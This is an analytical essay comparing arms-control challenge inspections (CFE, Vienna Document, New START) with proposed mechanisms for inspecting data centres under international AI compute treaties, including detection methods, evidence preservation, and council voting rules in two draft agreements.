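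The right to refuse weakens these inspections. A state that refuses must give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contains no weapons limited by the treaty, but it has broken no rule, whereas refusing a chemical weapons inspection would be a breach. The accuser loses little in the short run, because the refused request does not count against the quota and the team can immediately name another area or a declared site. But a government hiding a tank regiment could refuse access to the area where it was hidden and then accept an inspection elsewhere.

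Russia eventually went further than refusing single visits. It suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and stopped complying entirely in 2015, as Davis recounts in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*. It cited American plans for bases in Bulgaria and Romania. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, adds that Russia thought the inspections too intrusive and tried to foil them. Russia had still not formally withdrawn when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the treaty's ban on refusing inspections of declared sites had no effect once Russia stopped applying the treaty.

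### The Vienna Document and the invasion of Ukraine

The Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement among 57 states, developed from the 1986 Stockholm Document. Its members exchange data about their forces, announce large exercises and accept up to three inspections a year, according to the OSCE, the European security organisation that oversees it.

Russia must accept three inspections a year, the same number as Luxembourg, and the other 56 states have to share that quota. Friendly governments could use up a state's quota early in the year, before anyone else had a reason to inspect. The CFE Treaty made this harder by limiting each state to five inspections a year of any one member of its own group.

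A state can also avoid scrutiny without refusing anything. The Vienna Document requires states to announce exercises of more than 9,000 troops and to allow observation of those with more than 13,000. NATO members complained that Russia split large exercises into parts, each below 13,000, to avoid admitting observers.

In April 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to call a meeting and ask for an explanation. Russia reportedly stayed away. It did accept a Swiss inspection of the Voronezh and Belgorod regions that May, and the report remains restricted to the participating states. The system appears to have worked in that case, but by November thousands of Russian troops were again massing near the border.

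Latvia then arranged to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions from 24 to 29 January 2022. Russia refused on 21 January, citing Covid-19, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Russia’s Defence Ministry declines Latvian OSCE inspection and publishes false statements*. The ministry says Russia nevertheless announced on its website that four Latvian inspectors had arrived. Latvia's defence minister called the pandemic a poor excuse and said the refusal raised strong suspicions that Russia had something to hide.

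Inspections could go ahead during the pandemic. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2020), part of the US military, described a Vienna Document inspection involving American and Russian personnel in northern Germany in August 2020, before vaccines were available. Latvia itself let Russian officers make similar visits in the last two months of 2021.

Belarus also cited Covid-19 when it turned down a Latvian visit in February, as the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic countries request Belarus to provide additional explanations* reports. Latvia had requested the visit under a separate bilateral agreement, so the Vienna Document's quota did not apply. Belarus was about to hold a joint exercise with Russia, which it said was too small to report.

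On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain its military activity. Russia missed the 48-hour deadline and did not attend the follow-up meetings on 15 and 18 February. By then it had roughly 190,000 troops around Ukraine, and on 24 February they attacked.

Davis credits the Vienna Document with drawing attention to the build-up, though it could not reverse it. That seems fair. Latvia did not need a council's permission to request an inspection, and Russia's refusal gave other governments a warning almost five weeks before the invasion. But they could not learn from the refusal what the troops in Bryansk and Smolensk were preparing to do, which the inspectors had wanted to find out.

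Russia announced before the invasion that it would stop hosting these inspections, and it later also withheld its annual military data. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*, quotes the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, as saying that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information". An army at war has good reason to worry about that, but the argument is less persuasive as a defence of Russia's conduct, because Russia had closed its territory to inspectors while still denying that it planned an attack.

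### Missile inspections at listed sites

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. New START, in force from 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Both treaties allowed inspections at short notice, but only at sites on an agreed list.

The United States created an agency in 1988 to carry out the INF inspections. The U.S. Code's *Section 2595* lists inspections in eight countries, from Germany to Turkmenistan. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, watching every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This was close to the opposite of a challenge inspection, because the inspectors stayed continuously at a known site.

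Neither treaty let inspectors go anywhere they liked. The most likely reason is that if Washington could demand to enter a site in Russia, Moscow could demand to enter a comparable site in the United States. A similar concern gave Washington second thoughts in the chemical weapons talks.

The two governments could also use satellites to search for undeclared launchers, which are large and hard to hide. The INF Treaty and the earlier START agreement forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means. In the database used by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, all ten clauses of this kind and all seven bans on concealment come from treaties between two states. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on what satellites could not detect, such as the number of warheads on a missile. They would also have missed a missile at an unlisted site if satellites had failed to detect it.

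New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten Type One inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones. During a Type One inspection of a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

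Even a quota of ten missiles a year can deter widespread cheating at listed sites, provided that the inspections take place. Suppose a state had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and the other side spent all ten Type One inspections on missiles chosen at random. The chance of missing every overloaded missile would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding at least one in the first year and an 88% chance over two years.

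### How the New START inspections ended

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They began discussing a return in mid-2021 but could not agree on terms. In August 2022 Russia used a provision of the treaty's protocol to bar inspections at all its covered sites, complaining of obstacles to its own access to American sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*.

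In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but other governments could no longer check this on site.

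The US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) calls this a "purported suspension" and says the United States could not certify Russia's compliance. Russia had also stopped sending the notifications that Washington used to track changes in its arsenal. A US compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* said that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspections could have narrowed that uncertainty, though inspecting ten missiles a year would not have established an exact total.

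In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. The United States had not responded when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reported that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. If they did agree, that alone would not restore inspections of missile bases.

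Without a council, no group of abstaining governments can block an inspection, but the inspected state can still refuse it or suspend the whole agreement. A council could not have forced Russia to open its bases, just as the IAEA's Board could not force North Korea to open its waste sites. But it could have produced a collective finding on compliance. Under New START, one party accused the other of non-compliance, and no other government had to take a position.

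### Who sends the inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution, such as the OPCW or the IAEA, 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties in the study used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time.

They suggest that two states can manage mutual inspections, but large groups find them hard to coordinate. The number of pairs supports this. The Vienna Document's 57 members form 1,596 pairs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 form 18,528. They also argue that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as political. A determined government can still dismiss them, as Russia did with the OPCW's findings on Syria.

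The percentages are less precise than their decimal points suggest. They come from a two-day research event in April 2026 that used the database of 99 mechanisms, which covers treaties from 1959 to 2015, and they were reported without the number of cases behind each one. If 47.4% meant nine cases out of 19, for example, one more case would change it by about five percentage points. The percentages also describe what negotiators chose and don't measure whether those choices worked.

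Even taken at face value, 47.4% means that multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors slightly less than half the time. The CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document both had many members and no inspectorate. The number of members also matters when a state stops cooperating. Russia's suspension of New START alone ended any prospect of inspections under that treaty. After Russia stopped supplying its Vienna Document data, 50 other states still submitted theirs for 2023 by February of that year.

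## Inspecting a suspected data centre

The CFE Treaty lets a host keep inspectors out of any room whose doors are too narrow for a tank. An AI compute treaty could not use such a simple test, because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips in the same room. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, six of which include challenge inspections. Nobody has yet carried out such an inspection of a data centre, so the evidence consists of published designs, a few measurements and many estimates.

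### What the treaty would limit

The proposals limit how many AI chips someone may hold without monitoring, how large a cluster (a group of chips wired together to work on one job) may be, and how much computation may go into training a model. They often count chips in H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, and computation in arithmetic operations.

The proposed limits are far apart. Four of the eight proposals set a ceiling on training. The lowest is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one is 10<sup>25</sup>, and two are 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times the lowest. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, which is an assumption, clusters of different sizes would reach the ceilings in these times:

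| Ceiling on training | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Inspectors could mostly ignore a site with 10,000 chips under the highest ceiling, but under the lowest, its operator could break the treaty within a few days.

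A challenge could arise from a suspicion that a state has a data centre it never declared, or that a declared data centre is doing forbidden work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction. Inspectors looking for an undeclared data centre would have to examine a building and its contents, much as chemical inspectors were meant to do. The older treaties offer little help with checking a declared one, because inspectors would have to establish what its computers had already done.

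### Leads that could justify a request

The best outward sign of a large data centre is its cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates a building's power use by counting the cooling units and fans around it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. The chillers at a 1,000-chip site look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

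The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single open study. A program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the study did not test sites that someone was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out with full confidence.

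Infrared images can reveal heat from a concealed site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers them promising, but notes that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of 100,000 H100s on the seabed and finds that thermal images would probably miss them outside shallow, calm water. Construction would be harder to hide, since the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships and perhaps 20 to 30 that could lay the power cable. The paper considers it more likely that a cheating state would build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

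A steady electrical load of 10 megawatts, day and night, is unusual, but it doesn't prove that a site is a data centre, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories have one too. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has been turned into a secret data centre. Surveying a whole industry might work better than challenging one site, since no government would have to accuse another.

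More detailed power readings might distinguish training from other work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that takes 20 readings a second. In its basic case, the equipment between the chips and the meter passes the power signal through unchanged. A state trying to hide training could try to smooth the signal with batteries. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this kind of classification to be difficult against a well-resourced state, though easier if inspectors can briefly see the code.

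Sales records cover far more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them, while the large sites it has located house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. However, a sales record identifies the buyer, which may be a shell company, but not the chips' current location. Building permits and orders for chillers or transformers are more useful for choosing a site to inspect because they usually include an address.

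An insider may be the only good lead on forbidden work at a declared site, since the building looks the same whatever it computes. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but of uncertain value, because a secret project might employ only a few loyal people. An inspection request could also expose the source. If an AI treaty copied the chemical treaty's rule on sharing evidence with the council, it would probably need to let the accuser withhold the source's name and other identifying details.

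### What inspectors would do on site

Inspectors would begin by counting chips and comparing their serial numbers with the declared inventory and the sales records. At an undeclared site, this could be enough to prove a violation. If the treaty requires states to declare every large cluster, a thousand unreported chips violate it regardless of what they were computing.

A declared site with 10,000 H100s, at the usual eight per server, has 1,250 servers. Inspectors would not need to open them all. If 25 servers contained undeclared chips, opening 150 at random would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 25.

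Inspectors would next examine the network links to see whether the chips can work as a single cluster. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 chips in which 256 switches connect to another 36 in racks of their own. A host that claimed to run only small, separate jobs would have to explain why it had bought that second layer of switches. Scher and Thiergart propose also restricting the links. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside, enough for sending text answers to users but not for the traffic of a large training run. Inspectors could check the restriction without seeing any code.

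To find out what the chips had been used for, inspectors would need records of which programs ran on which chips and when, along with saved copies of models. A host can falsify these, so Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the host has to account for enough chip-hours to show that too few remain for a violation.

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 700,000 of them, on the same 40% assumption. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 90% of the month's chip-hours to rule out a forbidden run, and more than 99% of the year's if the host could have spread the run over a year. With a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup>, the site could not have broken the limit in a year, so inspectors could rule out a forbidden run over that period without any records. A low ceiling thus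 requires a much more intrusive inspection.

Inspectors could test the records by re-running parts of a declared training run. For each part, they would start from the model saved at its beginning, repeat the computation with the same code and data, and compare the result with the next saved model. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the material, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests for code and data written to fool such a check.

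### What existing tools can do

| Task | Possible with existing tools | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | Yes, with physical access | A complete register to compare them with |
| Make sure declared chips stay in place | Yes, with cameras and repeat visits | Chips that report their location and resist tampering |
| Check how chips are connected | Largely, by inspecting cables and switches | Trusted devices that record the traffic |
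| Establish what chips computed | Only partly, from logs and interviews | Secure meters, trusted logs and a shared data centre |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". It also cites an assessment that the most demanding level of auditing, which uses short-notice visits and continuous monitoring to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. The two judgements are compatible, because counting chips is much easier than detecting deception by a government that has prepared for the visit.

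Experts disagree about how soon the missing devices could be ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, estimates for building verification into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

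Work on prototypes has started. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, but so far it is only a schematic design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in Nvidia chips, including some made while training was hidden inside other declared work. Engineers also need to know which rules to check. In the post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo, a builder of such tools, asks governments and companies for this guidance because some tools can test only one claim.

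Such devices would have to be in place before anyone made an accusation, since a meter installed on the day of the inspection can't record earlier activity. They could therefore help inspectors detect forbidden work at declared sites but not at undeclared ones, where inspectors would have to rely mainly on counting.

### How long the evidence lasts

Interruptions to training runs are routine. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A sudden stop in the logs would therefore not look suspicious. Because operators save their progress so that they can restart, a cheat could halt a forbidden job for an inspection and resume it afterwards.

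The times below are rough estimates, not measurements:

| Evidence | Time needed to remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| A running job | Minutes | Logs and saved models |
| Logs and saved models | Minutes to hours | Copies elsewhere, and what the staff remember |
| 10,000 chips | One to five days | Racks, cabling, purchase records, images of trucks |
| Chillers, transformers and power lines | Weeks or months | Foundations and older satellite images |

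The estimate for the chips assumes that one crew needs half an hour to remove and load a server. Six crews working day and night could clear 1,250 servers in about 104 hours, and 20 crews could do it in about 31. A site with 100,000 chips would take six crews six weeks.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 120 hours can pass between notice of an inspection and access to an undeclared site. On these estimates, that is long enough to remove 10,000 chips from a hall but not to dismantle its cooling plant. Inspectors might find a building that had clearly been a data centre, but no evidence of whose chips it had held or what they had been used for. The accuser should watch for trucks by satellite during this time, because a convoy leaving the day after notification would itself be evidence.

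Inspectors would get into a declared site sooner under the chemical weapons treaty's rules, perhaps a day and a half after notice. Shorter notice would help them find chips before the operator moves them, but it would do little to save files. Even the treaty's minimum notice of 12 hours before the team lands gives the operator ample time to wipe a disk.

### What the host would have to freeze

An AI treaty would need a duty to preserve evidence from the moment the host is notified of an inspection. The host would have to leave chips, disks and network cables in place, stop automatically deleting logs and saved models, and postpone software updates that might overwrite records. It would also have to keep its door records and camera footage, and the electricity supplier would have to keep its meter readings.

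It is harder to decide whether the computers should keep running. Cutting the site's outside connections would stop the host from moving files away, but it would also cut off hospitals, banks or anyone else who used the site. A compromise would let existing services continue but forbid new training jobs and large data transfers.

A freeze still relies on the suspect to comply, just as the chemical treaty at first relies on the host to log its own departing vehicles. At declared sites, the treaty could require operators to send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of their logs every hour. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the log file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. It would expose later tampering without revealing the contents, but it could not show that the log was originally accurate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests starting with cryptographic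 audit trails of this general kind because secure chips will take years.

The treaty could also make the loss of records a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure. An operator that wiped its disks when notified of an inspection would then have broken the treaty, even if nobody learned what was on them. Disks sometimes fail by accident, so governments would argue over some cases, but requiring a second copy elsewhere would leave operators fewer excuses.

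### Model weights, customers and military work

A data centre may hold three kinds of secrets: model weights, customers' private data and classified work. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the same chips for classified work, and Harack and colleagues assume that a future treaty might have to cover even that work.

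Some of the managed-access methods from chemical inspections would work well. Random selection suits a data centre better than a laboratory, because rows of servers look alike and do similar jobs. The host could escort the inspectors, cover screens and labels, and forbid phones and storage devices without preventing a chip count.

Other methods could hide the evidence the inspectors came to find. A cover over a rack conceals the number of chips in it. Logging off the computers hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, who are looking for chemicals, but in a data centre the computers are what they need to examine. The chemical treaty also requires the host to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the accusation. This would be hard in a data centre, because a locked rack doing military work looks the same as one training a forbidden model.

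Inspectors could get answers to narrow questions without seeing the private data involved. Recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which can run a program on private data and release only the result. Both sides would review the program beforehand. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that confidential computing would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount. The board also suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together.

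A cruder option is to switch the equipment off. In the monitoring system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, chips that nobody can verify are switched off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. A host could choose this instead of opening a military hall to inspectors. It would stop any violation from continuing, but the inspectors would learn nothing about how the chips had been used, and a defence ministry might refuse to give up its computers. States could avoid some of these disputes by keeping military work out of large commercial data centres from the start.

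### Clusters too small to find

All of this assumes that the accuser can name a site, and a challenge inspection visits only one. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which spreading the work across sites loses little efficiency. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would have the same raw computing power as one with 10,000, and each could pass for an ordinary commercial building. The world has between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres of at least that size, not counting any that are disguised. Research into new AI methods may need even fewer chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

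Spreading computing across more sites also creates risks for the cheating party. More sites mean more staff who might talk, and sites that train a model together must exchange data constantly, so inspecting one might lead inspectors to the others.

The main reply is that other layers of verification have to deal with small clusters, above all tracking chips from the factory. Tracking is feasible because so few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the treaty registered every new chip, a secret cluster could use only chips made before the treaty or diverted by smugglers.

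The older chips could still be enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China started a year before a deal and that the United States enforced its side competently. The group, whose estimate is quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, stresses how uncertain it is. Those shares of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips.

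If those chips were all H100s and could work together, the smaller number of chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a day and a half but would need four years to perform 10<sup>27</sup>. The larger number could perform 10<sup>27</sup> in a little over three months. Chip tracking therefore works well for a treaty that has a high ceiling and starts before many chips have gone missing, but poorly for one with a low ceiling. It will become less effective if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computation.

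## Who would authorise an AI inspection: draft agreements and voting rules compared

No treaty gives anyone the power to send inspectors to a data centre. Two published drafts with full legal texts would create that power, and both borrow the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless its council votes to stop it, while the drafts require the council's approval. Under one draft, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

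### Talks, but no inspectors

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), these arrangements are not arms control because neither includes any means of enforcement or verification. They are closer to the voluntary steps that Cold War rivals took to avoid misunderstandings.

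In mid-November the incident channel was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover incident alerts and good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards Trump said Washington was working on a deal with Beijing over sales of older American chips, Infostart's *Donald Trump súlyos kijelentést tett az adatközpontokról* (2026) reports. None of this would let foreign inspectors into a data centre. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

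American AI companies have promised in a White House accord to find and fix security problems. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that the accord sets no reporting deadlines and does not require companies to notify regulators. No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents either. The US government would have to close that gap before it could tell a foreign inspectorate with any confidence what American companies were running.

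Researchers have gone further than governments. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, explored how far the two countries could cooperate on checking AI commitments. But much of the work is about technology. Koopmanschap and Barten left institutions and sovereignty out of their comparison of eight proposals, so it does not address who should authorise an inspection.

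### Eight votes out of fifteen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The treaty published with the book, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and warn that they are not well versed in international law.

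The draft sets up an agency with a 15-seat executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the other ten seats have two-year terms. No member has a veto. A member state can request a challenge inspection, or the council can propose one itself, using what the agency's staff have learned from intelligence services and whistleblowers. The second route improves on the Chemical Weapons Convention because an inspection could happen without one government publicly accusing another.

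Once the council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, whereas chemical weapons inspectors may not search people or their private cars. Unless those officials are already in the country, most of the 24 hours could pass before they reach the site. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

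The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model for these inspections but don't explain why they replaced its vote to block an inspection with a vote to authorise one. They took the council's voting procedures from the IAEA, which may explain the change. Borrowing those procedures also leaves the threshold unclear. The inspection article, in the version published by If Anyone Builds It, requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of the 15 members. However, the IAEA counts only votes cast, and another clause in the draft applies the same rule to technical changes.

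If seven members supported an inspection, three opposed it and five abstained, it would fail by one vote under the first reading and pass by seven to three under the second. A real treaty would need to state which reading applies, so that the council does not have to argue about it during its first contested request.

The accuser and the accused can both vote. Assuming a threshold of eight, if the United States accused China, it would need seven more votes from the 13 members outside the dispute. China could not block the inspection alone, but seven abstentions or absences among those 13 would block it. Excluding both parties would make approval harder, because the accuser would then need eight of the 13.

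The inspection article sets no deadline for the council's decision. The chemical weapons council has 12 hours to decide and the planned test-ban council would have 96, but members of this council could keep asking for more information, which the article expressly allows. Under a green-light rule, a delay blocks the inspection for as long as it lasts. If the suspected state has a seat on the council, it also learns about the request before the 24 hours for access begin. A data centre's operator could use that time to wipe logs and remove chips.

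### When the suspect has to agree

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Many of its clauses match the book's, including the 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 inspections. The main difference is that its council starts with only two members, the United States and China. The council can add others, but MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of those two.

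The draft's Article III requires consensus for every proactive decision by the council, and Article X repeats the requirement for challenge inspections. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, could therefore each veto challenge inspections on their own territory. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, for example, inspectors could go only if China did not object.

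Changing the threshold would not help, because a majority of two is two. The next table shows what would happen on a two-member council if the United States requested an inspection and China objected:

| Rule | Who can decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Green light, consensus | Both | No inspection |
| Green light, majority of all members | Both, with two votes needed | No inspection |
| Green light, inspected state excluded | The United States alone | The inspection goes ahead |
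| Green light, both parties excluded | Nobody | No inspection |
| Red light, majority of all members to stop it | Both, with two votes needed | The inspection goes ahead |
| Red light, both parties excluded | Nobody | The inspection goes ahead |

In every row, either the accuser or the accused gets its way automatically. A two-member council cannot neutrally judge a dispute between its own members, whatever its voting rule. If the United States and China want to inspect each other, it would be simpler to give each side the right to a fixed number of inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missile bases.

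Enlarging the council would not solve the problem if decisions still required consensus, because each new member could also veto an inspection. Under majority rule, a third member would have the deciding vote whenever the other two disagreed, and it is hard to think of a government that both would trust with that. The book's 15-seat council would spread the decision among more members, but both powers would have to accept being outvoted.

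MIRI's drafters chose this arrangement because they want a council that can act quickly and reflects who has power over AI, and because they doubt that either country would join on other terms. Their two-member council could work well against a third country that worried both powers. But if the suspect were a close partner of one of them, that power could protect it without any other votes.

The veto also matters less at declared sites, where the draft provides other access. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present in the building. Both countries could also place auditors in organisations doing high-risk research, and each would run its own verification programme using everything the agreement's technical staff collected. Inspectors would in effect be permanently present, as American inspectors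 were at the Votkinsk missile factory. But challenge inspections are meant for suspected sites, including undeclared ones, where the host's veto would apply in full.

#### Force without a vote

Article XII allows much stronger action without the council's approval. A party with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence may sabotage the work through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroy the chips by military force. The council reviews the action afterwards. The United States could therefore strike a Chinese data centre without a council vote, even though China could veto an inspection of the same site.

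The drafters think the agreement needs this threat to be effective. The threat would give a suspect a strong reason to admit inspectors, so China might choose not to use its veto. But it would also let a frustrated accuser bypass the inspection system, much as the United States, Britain and France did when they bombed the Barzah research centre without requesting an inspection. The draft lists steps to try before using force outside an emergency, including sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it does not list a challenge inspection. Adding one would improve the draft, because an innocent state could then clear itself before anyone attacked.

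### A second veto, over the inspectors

Even an approved inspection could stall under either draft. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the members of the team, so a government that wanted to hide something could reject one inspector after another. The drafts tell the agency to keep lists of approved inspectors, but neither inspection article stops a state from withdrawing its approval after an inspection is requested. The approval clause also fails to cover an inspection that the council proposes itself, since there would be no requesting state to approve the team.

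A host could have good-faith reasons to be suspicious of inspectors. They might see model weights or classified work, and they would have skills that AI companies pay well for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put IAEA and OPCW inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on the most advanced AI. A host could reasonably fear that an inspector would join a competitor the following year.

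The treaty could protect hosts without giving them a veto over each inspection. Once a year, each state could strike a limited number of names from the agency's list of inspectors, and it would have to accept anyone who remained. Paying inspectors more and making them wait before working for an AI company would address the career problem more directly than letting suspects choose their inspectors.

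### Letting measurements start an inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues go further and propose that an inspection could start without an accusation from a state. A new organisation would run a global monitoring network to collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that operators supply voluntarily. An anomaly in these data could automatically trigger an inspection. States could also request inspections, and staff would make routine visits to the largest sites.

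Under the proposal, an instrument reading would trigger an inspection automatically. This is meant to address the most common failure on record, in which no state is willing to make an accusation. It would also make an inspection less of an insult, because the reason for it would be the reading. The planned test-ban organisation has sensors too, but its members would still have to request an inspection and win a vote.

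The share of inspections that find a violation depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the network monitors 10,000 buildings, ten of which contain illegal clusters. If it detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, it will trigger about 109 inspections, and only nine will find a violation. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 19, and nearly half would find a violation. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones on sites that a government was trying to hide.

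False alarms make inspections routine, so a visit no longer marks a country as a suspect, but they also use up inspectors' time and expose more secrets. If half of the 10,000 buildings were in one country, the less accurate system would trigger about 55 inspections there, nearly three times the annual limit in the two drafts. Somebody would then have to choose which inspections to carry out, which would reopen the argument about who decides.

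A suspected state might also control some of the data. It could falsify the records of a state-owned electricity company, and it would be unlikely to volunteer readings from a secret site. Export records would be harder for it to falsify because they come from the seller. Combining several sources would therefore make the trigger more reliable, provided that no single government could disable it by withholding its own data.

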